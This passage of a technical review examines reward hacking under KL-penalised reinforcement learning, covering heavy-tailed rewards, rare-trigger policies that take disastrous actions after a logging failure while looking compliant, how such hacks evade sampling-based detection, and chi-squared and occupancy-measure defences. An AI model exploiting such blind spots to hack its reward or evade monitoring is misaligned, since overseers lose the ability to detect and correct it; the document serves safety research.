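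Zhou considers the results consistent with those of Kwa and colleagues, whose reward scores had no upper limit and so avoided the first problem. Kwa and colleagues plotted their estimates of the index across a range of thresholds. These estimates should settle at one value if the tail is heavy, but they did not for the sequences written by Llama, so the plot gave no evidence of a heavy tail. Zhou points out, however, that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or analyse how stable its parameters were. Even an exact index of zero would not rule out a tail heavy enough for Theorem 1, because lognormal distributions and tails like exp(−√t) are that heavy and have an index of zero.

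*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt. Its proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how rewards approach their maximum, and Theorem 1 cannot apply to these rewards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small Qwen model to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with token sequences that need not form meaningful text. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Skywork's scores kept rising, while those of a separate reward model rose and then fell. This shows that optimization can find abnormally high rewards in a current reward model. However, the heavier tail appeared in rewards under the trained policy, while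 the theorem concerns rewards under the reference policy. A tail can also be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light.

### Training with artificially heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also trained the language model Pythia 1B on a deliberately flawed reward. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared in the answer. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to target a set KL value. Midway through training, the answers were readable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they contained huge numbers of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment shows a standard KL controller may not prevent such a collapse. It does not demonstrate the high proxy reward at near-zero KL described in Theorem 1, because the model exploited the error frequently and the paper does not report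 the final KL.

Zhang and colleagues raised each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which changed the size of the rewards but not the ranking of the answers. Under a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model first rose and then fell sharply. Best-of-n would have picked the same answers either way, because it uses only the ranking. A heavy tail in the scores can therefore harm a KL-penalised policy without affecting best-of-n.

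### Whether anyone would notice

The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that training was unlikely to produce such a policy unless some of the extreme outcomes occurred during training. The commenter argued that rewards large enough to change the policy despite their rarity would then be easy to spot as outliers.

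The author accepted this and changed the post to say that telling the policy from the reference by its actions is "difficult" rather than "impossible". The remaining worry was that, under future training methods, a system might learn to pursue reward so well that it carries out a hack it never tried in training, or might learn from situations it simulates internally, where nobody sees the rewards. The author had no particular evidence that the field is moving in this direction.

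The worked example supports the objection. The reference policy earns a reward above a million only once in a trillion episodes, so a training run of a million episodes has about a one-in-a-million chance of including one. Ordinary trial and error would therefore almost never discover the hacking policy. If it did, the hack would be visible in a log of rewards as soon as it occurred, but someone who read 10,000 random episodes of the finished policy would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

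The danger is greater where extreme rewards are easier to reach. The post lists financial returns, personal wealth, bugs in physics simulators, and ratings on an unlimited scale, where a policy might persuade the rater to give an enormous number.

### Bounding the reward or replacing KL

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, but the bound must be low to rule out large gains at small KL divergence. In the worked example, capping rewards at one million only halves the gain, from 20 to 10, at the same 0.00015 nats. With a cap of 100, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain of any policy at that divergence to less than 0.9.

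Capping the reward can also make it wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. Clipping removes its incentive to account for huge gains and losses. Suppose a trade earns £10,000 with probability 99.9% and otherwise loses £100 million, for an average loss of about £90,000. Clipping gains and losses at £1 million turns this into an apparent average gain of about £9,000. Theorem 1 needs only a heavy upper tail, so clipping gains but not losses would block its construction and keep the incentive to avoid ruin. The agent would still undervalue rare, very large profits.

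Clipping is safer when the reward is only a training signal. For example, developers of Atari-playing agents commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

A different divergence can also penalize the hack heavily. The policy in the worked example makes the extreme outcomes ten million times as likely as the reference does, which a cap on the likelihood ratio would forbid. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight than KL does. For this policy, the Rényi divergence of order 2, a function of the chi-squared divergence, is 4.6 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.00015 nats.

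Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for heavy tails like exp(−√t). The theorem does not cover power laws such as t⁻², and its bound does not shrink to zero as the divergence does. In their experiments, gold reward levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. But they used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalties were stronger than the KL penalty. Some of the improvement may come from policies staying closer to the reference policy.

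## Random environments: what a KL budget covers when chance plays a part

A language model that writes text without tools has a deterministic environment, but markets, roads and many of the tools that software agents call can respond differently to the same action. In a random environment, a policy can no longer produce every distribution over trajectories. The trajectory KL is still the sum of the per-step divergences, but it is now partly an average over the environment's random responses.

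### Choices and luck

The proof of Theorem 3, the heavy-tail result of Kwa and colleagues for language models, relies on deterministic transitions at one step. It reweights the reference policy's trajectories by their return, then defines a policy that takes each action in each state as often as it occurs there in the reweighted trajectories. If transitions are deterministic, running this policy reproduces the reweighted trajectories exactly. If they are random, it does not, because the reweighting also makes lucky transitions more likely, which no policy can do.

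Suppose an agent buys, holds or sells one share a day and trades too little to move the price. Its daily profit can exceed t with a probability of about t⁻² because prices jump. If buying earns 1 on average, holding 0 and selling −1, then by Pinsker's inequality a policy within 0.00015 nats of the reference can gain at most 0.017 per decision. The construction in the previous section gained 20 at the same divergence, for a reward with the same tail.

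For a single decision, the theorem needs only a small repair. Let m(a) be the average reward after action a, taken over everything chance may do next. A policy π earns

average reward = Σ π(a) m(a),

so luck affects the average only through m. The construction from Theorem 1 works if m(a) is heavy-tailed when the reference chooses a. If m(a) is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan formula applies with m in place of the reward, and the gain shrinks to zero with the KL. What counts is therefore the tail of the expected return given the action. This condition is harder to meet than a heavy tail in the return itself, because averaging over luck can make a tail lighter but never heavier.

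The trading agent becomes vulnerable if it also chooses how much to stake. Suppose each pound staked earns a penny on average, and the reference stakes more than s pounds with probability s⁻². The expected profit per action is then heavy-tailed, and a policy can make its average profit arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence by making enormous stakes slightly more likely. A plot of the reference's profits would not distinguish this agent from the first. Telling them apart would require repeating each action many times and averaging the results, and these averages settle slowly because tails like t⁻² give infinite variance.

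When the agent sees the result of a chance event before it acts, however, a small KL divergence from the reference policy can allow an infinite gain in average reward. Suppose the agent receives an offer that is worth more than w with probability 1/w, for any w above 1, and the reference accepts an offer worth w with probability 1/√w. The reference earns 2 on average. A policy that accepts every offer above a million and otherwise copies the reference has an infinite average reward at a KL of about 0.000007 nats, even though it cannot make large offers more common.

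### A budget saved for a rare trigger

The same arithmetic applies to disasters. Suppose something outside the agent's control, such as a failure of the logging system, happens in 1% of episodes. After it, the reference takes a disastrous action with a probability of one in a million, so the disaster has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per episode. The learned policy copies the reference in the other 99% of episodes and always takes the disastrous action after the failure. Its divergence is

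after the trigger: ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats
averaged over episodes: 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.138 nats.

The probability of disaster has risen from 10⁻⁸ to 1%, a factor of a million, even though the KL budget looks strict. This is consistent with the first section's bound on single events, which allows about 1.07% at this divergence. That bound limits the probability averaged over all episodes, but gives no protection in the episodes where the trigger occurs. If 10,000 copies of the agent share the trigger, as they would in a market crash, they all take the action on the same day.

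Measuring the KL may not reveal the problem either. A sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the measured divergence is exactly zero.

When a policy maximises reward within a KL budget, a situation's rarity alone doesn't affect how much of the budget is worth using there. Rarity reduces the situation's contributions to average reward and average KL by the same factor, so the policy uses its budget wherever a nat of KL gains the most reward. Rare situations are dangerous when the proxy reward is badly wrong in them, for example because a logging failure lets the agent report its own score.

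Cohen and colleagues' stricter definition does not average over chance. They compute the KL between the two policies' action sequences for each possible sequence of observations and take the largest value. Under this definition, the trigger policy has a divergence of 13.8 nats, far over the budget. A policy that keeps the maximum at 0.138 nats can take the disastrous action at most 1.6% of the time after the trigger, or in 0.016% of all episodes. The limit is not lower because the definition still averages over the agent's own random choices.

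Limiting the maximum also restricts useful changes. Suppose a support agent handles 100 equally common kinds of request, and the reference nearly always solves 99 of them but solves the last only 1% of the time. Learning to solve that kind every time requires 4.6 nats when such a request arrives, or 0.046 nats on average. A limit on the maximum that permits this would also permit 4.6 nats after the logging failure, enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million action to 38%. A designer who knows which observations call for large changes could set a separate limit for each, but a single limit high enough for the useful changes also permits dangerous ones.

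Sampling cannot establish the maximum, because the worst sequence of observations may never turn up in a test. The definition also includes sequences that the environment would never produce. An agent can still enforce the limit while running. At each step it adds the KL between its own action probabilities and the reference's to a running total, and it follows the reference exactly once the total reaches the limit. The limit then holds whatever the agent observes, but an agent that uses up its budget early cannot improve on the reference later in the episode.

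### Optimism about luck

With a KL penalty and no chance events, the best policy reweights each trajectory's reference probability by exp(reward/β), which is the tilted form from the first section. In a random environment, this formula would also change the probabilities of chance events.

Suppose a safe action pays 1, while a gamble pays 4 with probability 20% and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −0.8. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and β is 1. The table compares four distributions.

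| Distribution | Chance of gambling | Chance that a gamble wins | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Tilted trajectories | 80% | 99% | 3.36 |
| Policy that copies the tilted action probabilities | 80% | 20% | −0.44 |
| Best policy under the KL penalty | 14% | 20% | 0.74 |

The tilted distribution has an average reward of 3.36, but under it the gamble wins 99% of the time. A policy that copies its action probabilities still faces the gamble's real odds and does worse than the reference. The best policy weights each action's reference probability by exp(m(a)/β), where m(a) is the action's expected reward, and mostly avoids the gamble.

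Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this error through control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. One assumes that the agent behaved optimally and asks which actions it probably took. With deterministic dynamics, exact inference gives the policy that maximises reward plus an entropy term, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions. With random dynamics, the value of an action becomes

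Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln( average of exp(V(s′)) ),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) its value. A single very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is unlikely and the other outcomes are terrible. In the example, the formula values the gamble at 2.4 and the safe action at 1.

According to Levine, the optimism arises because the inference lets the agent influence its environment subject to a penalty, much as it can change its own behaviour. Holding the dynamics fixed and searching only over policies removes the optimism, because the formula then becomes r(s,a) plus the ordinary average of V(s′). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise treats the optimism as an artifact of exact inference. Ordinary training with a KL penalty avoids this problem because it averages reward over what the real environment does. The problem arises when a designer computes or samples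 the tilted trajectories and takes the policy from them.

### Policies that imitate lucky episodes

Return-conditioned policies have a closely related flaw. Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action given the situation and the total reward the episode went on to earn. To use it, one specifies a high reward and takes the actions it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail however much data the model has.

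Their simplest example has three actions, which the recorded policy chose equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third never gives 1, so a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 came from the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore chooses the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by choosing the first action.

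Paster and colleagues prove that a policy given such a request achieves the goal every time if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A total reward usually doesn't meet this condition, because successful episodes are luckier than average.

The ESPER method replaces the reward each episode earned with an expected reward. A network first sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and is trained so that knowing an episode's group does not help a second network predict the environment's random responses. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average reward and trains the policy on those labels. These averages play the same role as m(a) in the repaired theorem, but for groups of episodes instead of single actions.

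The comparison used three random tasks, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1. In Connect Four, the opponent could not play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the data came from a policy that always played there and presumably won when the opponent failed to block it. Another task was a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, in which the agent had to build a tile of 128. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the value of each action, was a baseline.

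| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for the return-conditioned policy is uncertain. The paper's table gives 0.8, but its text says the policy could not exceed 0.2, a win rate of 60%. In 2048, as the theory predicts, the return-conditioned policy did no better when trained on all five million steps than on 5% of them. The results come from three random seeds per task. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment to sort the episodes.

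Building a quantilizer by imitating the best recorded episodes, as Carey did, can lead to the same mistake if scores depend on luck, because the imitator learns the actions of the luckiest players as well as the most skilful. The cap on the likelihood ratio is then no longer guaranteed either, because it applied to the selected episodes, and running the imitator in the real environment does not reproduce them.

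### The Bayesian reading of a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution, which is the optimal policy, as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward. Training with a KL penalty moves the model towards this posterior. This explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses this result to discuss how safely one can steer a model trained to predict text, since a model fine-tuned with a KL penalty approximates the original model updated on new evidence.

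Korbak and colleagues define the posterior over complete texts, with no environment involved, and a language model can represent any such distribution. If an agent acts in a random environment, the posterior also includes an update about luck. A good episode is evidence both that the agent chose well and that conditions outside its control, such as tools, prices or other drivers, happened to be favorable. The agent can adopt only the update about its own choices.

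For any policy, the penalised objective still equals β ln Z minus β times the KL between the policy's trajectory distribution and the tilted one, but this KL can no longer reach zero. In the gambling example, the best policy is 1.47 nats from the posterior, and the policy that uses the posterior's action probabilities is 2.57 nats away. The Bayesian reading therefore holds only approximately, and the optimal policy is the available policy closest to the posterior.

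The best policy's distribution over trajectories is a more useful target. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that even with random transitions, any policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is exactly β times the KL divergence from its trajectory distribution to the best policy's.

### Repeated bad luck and the likelihood ratio

Chance also removes a safeguard that the KL penalty provides in deterministic environments. At each step, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability of action a by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) is the best penalised return from state s, and Q(s,a) is the reward plus the average of V over the next states. Without discounting, the logarithms of these factors add up over an episode to

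(total reward − V(start) + total disappointment) / β.

A step's disappointment is the average of V over the possible next states minus V of the state the agent reached. In a deterministic environment, it is always zero. If total reward also lies between 0 and H, no trajectory can become more than exp(H/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, a limit Liu attributes to earlier work. Under the same conditions, a trajectory with no reward cannot become more likely.

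In a random environment, an episode that earns nothing can become far more likely than it was under the reference policy. Suppose an agent may attempt a task up to three times. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, which pays 1 and ends the episode. The reference policy makes each attempt with probability 1% and otherwise gives up. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty makes the three attempts with probabilities of 73%, 70% and 60%. The probability of an episode with three failed attempts rises from one in eight million to 3.9%, a factor of about 308,000. In a deterministic environment with the same β and range of rewards, no episode could become more than about 22,000 times as likely, and an episode that earns nothing could not become more likely at all. If each failed attempt does some damage, repeated damage with no reward becomes far more common despite the penalty.

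Liu replaces the lost limit with a weaker one for discounted problems, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and H = 1/(1−γ). If an event has probability p under the best policy, its probability under the reference is at least

exp(−c₁H/β) · p^(1 + c₂H/β),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Take β = H and, for illustration, set both constants to 1. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the reference could then reach 0.016% under the best policy, compared with about 0.000003% under the deterministic limit. Liu also shows that a power of this order is unavoidable in some environments. The theorem applies only to the exact optimum, so it does not cover a partly trained policy.

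### Agents that use tools over many turns

Much of the theory of KL-penalised language-model training assumes that the environment is deterministic. *Q♯* (2025) explicitly assumes deterministic transitions. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) does so implicitly, by writing a tool's response as a function of the agent's call. This assumption is reasonable for a calculator or most program code, but not for live prices or a conversation with a customer.

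*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) presents a method that trains an agent on pairs of better and worse runs. It infers each run's reward from how much more likely the learned policy makes the run's actions than the reference policy does. By the formula above, this works only if the total disappointment is zero, so the paper restricts its training objective to deterministic transitions and attributes the remaining error to the randomness of the environment. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) allows random transitions, provided the agent can return to earlier states while learning, which is possible in a simulator but not in a market or on a road.

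Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply the Bayesian reading to tool-using agents. They run several copies of an unmodified language model in parallel. At intervals they drop unpromising runs and duplicate promising ones, so the surviving runs approximate the tilted distribution. On simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat an agent trained with GRPO.

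Hwang and colleagues say that tool responses may be random, but their derivation merges the environment's transitions with the policy. Selection therefore favours lucky responses as well as good actions, although their value network learns to predict average future reward and so avoids the optimistic formula for luck still to come. In a simulator, favouring lucky responses is harmless if only the final result matters, because the lucky run happened and the user can keep it. With real purchases or trades, however, the discarded runs also happened, and their losses remain.

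## Chi-squared bounds on visited states: four simulated tasks

A policy's actions matter mainly because of the situations they lead to. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, therefore compare policies by the states they visit rather than the actions they choose in each state. Their 2025 revision, *Correlated Proxies*, adds a theorem based on chi-squared divergence that gives a lower bound on the true reward without requiring that reward to be computed during training.

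### A car beside a cliff

The motivating example is a car on a coastal road. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The proxy reward favours reaching the destination quickly and gives little weight to staying on the road. A slightly higher probability of turning sharply towards the edge is then enough to cause disaster.

Suppose that at each step before a crash, the reference policy steers the car off the cliff with probability one in a million, and the learned policy does so with probability 1%. After a crash, the car stays where it is and the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the KL divergence between their actions averages 0.04 nats per step. But the car spends half of its discounted time at the foot of the cliff under the learned policy, compared with 0.01% under the reference.

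The occupancy measure records these shares of time. For a state s and an action a, it is

occupancy(s,a) = (1−γ) · expected sum over t of γᵗ · [1 if sₜ = s and aₜ = a, otherwise 0].

The shares add up to 1, and a policy's return, scaled to a per-step average, is the average reward under its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function, including one that nobody has written down. In the cliff example, the KL divergence between the two policies' shares of time on and off the road is 3.9 nats.

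Large changes in actions can also be harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues use a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to the robot. The policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the reference than the policy that waters the most tomatoes when they are compared by KL between actions, but farther from it when they are compared by occupancy measure.

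They also prove that a penalty on the average divergence between actions cannot guarantee an improvement in every environment, however one measures or scales the divergence. In the proof, they choose the environment after the penalty, with a discount factor so close to 1 that a tiny average divergence adds up to a large total. If the discount factor is fixed, the action KL still offers some protection, because the data-processing inequality limits the KL between occupancy measures to at most the average action KL divided by 1−γ. For the car, this limit is 4.1 nats, slightly above the true 3.9, so the average of 0.04 nats is misleading mostly because it doesn't show how much divergence accumulates over time.

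### The theorem for correlated proxies

A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by that policy's occupancy measure. In traffic, for example, high average speed goes with short commutes as long as people drive normally. The two rewards can differ in any way on states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a policy for such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns.

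Chi-squared divergence is the average likelihood ratio under the first distribution, minus 1:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · P(x)/Q(x) − 1 = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

Let G be the learned policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference, and Δ its gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference. The theorem states that

Δ ≥ ( G − √((1−r²) · χ²) ) / r,

where χ² compares the occupancy measure of the learned policy with that of the reference.

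To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder W. Since the correlation is r, W has mean 0 and variance 1−r² under the reference. Its average under the learned policy is

Σ (learned − reference) · W = Σ ( (learned − reference)/√reference ) · ( √reference · W ) ≤ √χ² · √(1−r²),

where "learned" and "reference" stand for the two occupancy measures and the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So G is at most rΔ + √((1−r²)χ²), and solving for Δ gives the theorem. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the true reward or to have light tails. It needs only finite variances, and a learned policy that never visits a state-action pair the reference never visits.

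When χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.7 standard deviations, true reward rises by at least 0.29 standard deviations if r = 0.9. If r = 0.5, the bound allows true reward to fall by up to 0.33 standard deviations.

The same inequality, applied to the proxy itself, shows that G can never exceed √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than 44% of this maximum at r = 0.9, or more than 87% at r = 0.5. (The paper says that the bound decreases as r rises. According to its own lemma, the largest value the bound can take increases, from 0.27√χ² at r = 0.5 to 0.63√χ² at r = 0.9.)

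If proxy scores follow the same normal distribution on every prompt, the theorem guarantees that best-of-n sampling does not lower true reward for n up to 5 at r = 0.5 and up to about 55 at r = 0.9. For larger n, true reward may still rise, but the theorem does not rule out a fall.

KL cannot replace χ² here, because a policy can make rare extreme outcomes much more common while its KL stays small. Suppose all of the proxy's error lies in one state-action pair where the reference spends a millionth of its time. With a correlation of 0.9, the error there can be as large as 436 standard deviations. A policy that spends 1% of its time in that pair gains 4.4 standard deviations of proxy reward from error alone, with a KL of 0.08 nats. Its χ² is 100, so the theorem's bound subtracts the full 4.4 and does not guarantee any improvement.

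Whether any policy achieves a positive bound depends on the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, in some environments both rewards can improve but the bound is never positive. In others, the policy that maximises the bound has the highest true reward. The researchers therefore rely on experiments to show that the method is useful.

### Results in traffic, pandemic, glucose and language tasks

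Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on three simulators and on RLHF.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | imitates a standard model of human driving | average speed of all cars | short average commutes |
| Pandemic policy | imitates hand-written rules and real governments' strategies | leaves out the political cost of some decisions | includes that cost |
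| Blood glucose | imitates a feedback controller tuned for the simulator | gives priority to saving money on insulin | low health risk for the patient |
| RLHF | 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers | reward model with 70 million parameters | reward model with 8 billion parameters |

In the traffic task, a car controlled by the policy can exploit the proxy by stopping permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then never has to slow down for merging cars, but the cars behind the stopped one never reach the highway.

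The next table shows the median true reward over five training runs for each kind of penalty at its best coefficient. Higher scores are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
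| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visited states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| χ² on visited states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The evidence for comparing visited states is strongest in the glucose task. Penalties on actions did no better than the reference policy, while χ² on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, penalties on actions brought no clear gain, and the best occupancy penalty closed about a fifth of the gap. In traffic, every penalty prevented the collapse, but both penalties on states alone did slightly or much worse than the penalties on actions. The paper's claim that occupancy penalties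 consistently do better therefore holds only for the better of the two versions in each task.

The case for χ² over KL is weaker. KL on visited states had the best result in the pandemic task, and elsewhere the differences were often small. In RLHF a whole answer counts as one action, so the two kinds of comparison coincide and the experiment compares only χ² with KL. The medians differ by 0.13, less than the spread among the KL runs. The difference in reliability is clearer. In all five χ² runs, GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to the reference's between 52% and 54% of the time. With KL, four runs may have been just as good, but the worst won only 12% of the time, a case of reward hacking.

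Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a designer would not have. In traffic, the best coefficient for χ² on states and actions gave a score of −1.15. Halving it gave a median of −1.35, with very large variation between runs, and a quarter of it gave −54. Theory suggests a coefficient of √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but computing it also requires knowing r.

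### Estimating the divergence with a second network

A policy gives its action probabilities directly, but the time it spends in each state has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the learned policy's occupancy measure to the reference policy's with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of this ratio. Exponentiating the output, averaging over the learned policy's data and subtracting 1 gives χ².

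Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats this in rounds. In each round, it collects episodes from both policies, updates the discriminator, and reduces each proxy reward by an amount that grows with the estimated ratio. PPO then improves the policy on the adjusted rewards.

The theorem holds for the true χ² divergence, so the bound is too optimistic if the discriminator underestimates it. Underestimation is most likely in states the reference almost never visits. If a state accounts for one in a million of the reference's visits, a few thousand steps of reference data will almost certainly not include it, so the data can't distinguish that state from one a thousand times rarer.

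Two changes that stabilise training add to the problem. ORPO discards the highest and lowest 1% of values when it estimates χ². Suppose a policy spends 0.5% of its time in states that it visits 10,000 times as often as the reference does. Those states contribute 50 to the true χ² and nothing to the trimmed estimate. ORPO also limits the size of the penalty at each step (to 0.1 in the pandemic task, for example), so a large enough proxy reward can outweigh it. Without this limit, numerical errors stopped training. Raising or lowering the limit tenfold made little difference to the results.

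In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact log-ratio for one trained policy and found close agreement. But the full procedure can still produce a policy that falls short of the guarantee. When the coefficient equals the proxy's standard deviation, an exact solution earns at least as much true reward as the reference for any positive r. In the same task, the policy trained with that coefficient on states and actions scored −113.3, against −72.6 for the reference. The most likely cause is the approximations in training.

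The experiments therefore support ORPO as a practical method, but they do not establish the theorem's guarantee for the trained policies. Establishing it would require a reliable upper bound on each policy's χ², estimated from fresh episodes without trimming.

### Where preference data are thin

Chi-squared divergence also limits how much errors in a reward model can harm a language model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study training on a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference model's answers. A reward model fitted to such data has a small average error on the reference model's answers, but it can be badly wrong about answers the reference model seldom gives, because few comparisons include them.

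If the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε, the average error on another policy's answers is at most about ε√(1 + χ²), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. A small KL divergence does not limit the average error in this way. Huang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from answers whose reward is uncertain.

They illustrate this with an example that has four possible answers and a dataset of n comparisons. A safe answer has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare answers, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n) under the reference policy. There is a reasonable chance that neither appears in the data, which then can't be used to tell them apart. If training assigns the higher reward to the wrong one, the KL-penalised optimum gives the worthless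 answer 60% of the time, with n = 100 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1. Adding χ² to the KL penalty reduces this to 3%, and the policy gives the safe answer 93% of the time.

The KL method does considerably better with a coefficient of about 0.22, giving the safe answer 83% of the time. But even with the best coefficient for each method, the loss shrinks much more slowly as n grows under the KL penalty (roughly as 1/√n) than under the combined penalty (roughly as (ln n)/n). In a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix, the KL method does badly with every coefficient.

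Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO infers an answer's reward from ln z, where z is the answer's probability under the learned policy divided by its probability under the reference. χPO uses z + ln z instead, which corresponds to penalising both χ² and KL divergence. In the first section's example of a one-in-a-million answer that exploits a flaw, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 multiplied the odds of that answer by 22,000. The combined penalty made it about nine times as likely.

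The theorem for χPO compares the learned policy with any other policy one might have wanted. With a suitably chosen coefficient and a probability of at least 1−δ, the learned policy's average true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √( C · ln(N/δ) / n ).

Here R is the maximum reward, V limits the differences between inferred rewards, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, and C is the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison, equal to 1 + χ² as defined above. A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1% has C = 100. If that probability is one in a million, C is a million, and matching the policy takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. The reference itself has C = 1, so with enough data χPO cannot be much worse than the reference.

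The coverage assumption concerns only the policy one wants to match, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen. The theorem also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model (the odds of preferring one answer grow exponentially with the difference in reward) and that the available policies include the exact optimum under the combined penalty.

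The formula shows how the amount of data needed grows, but it gives no usable number for a large language model. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has ln N of about 11 billion, so the bound is vacuous at any realistic number of comparisons. Choosing the best coefficient also requires knowing C in advance. A coefficient that works for every comparison policy at once replaces √C with C, so matching rare behaviour takes even more data.

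### Planning for the worst true reward

The correlated-proxy theorem evaluates a policy against a loose estimate of the harm that the proxy's errors can do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the worst case directly. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, find the one under which the learned policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. The resulting bound is

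Δ ≥ rG − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − G²).

Subtracting G² tightens the bound because part of the divergence was necessary to raise the proxy reward, and this part also raises any reward positively correlated with the proxy. In the earlier example, with χ² = 1 and G = 0.7, the guaranteed gain at r = 0.9 rises from 0.29 to 0.32 standard deviations. At r = 0.5, the largest possible loss shrinks from 0.33 to 0.27.

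Both bounds are positive exactly when G exceeds √((1−r²)χ²), so the newer bound certifies improvement for the same policies as the older one. But the two bounds rank policies differently, so training with the newer one can select a better policy.

Liu and colleagues report that their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's in all five environments they tried. Their method optimises worst-case return, so this result mainly confirms that the optimisation works. They also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst-case reward is then a list of weights, which a designer can use to see which errors in the proxy would do the most damage.

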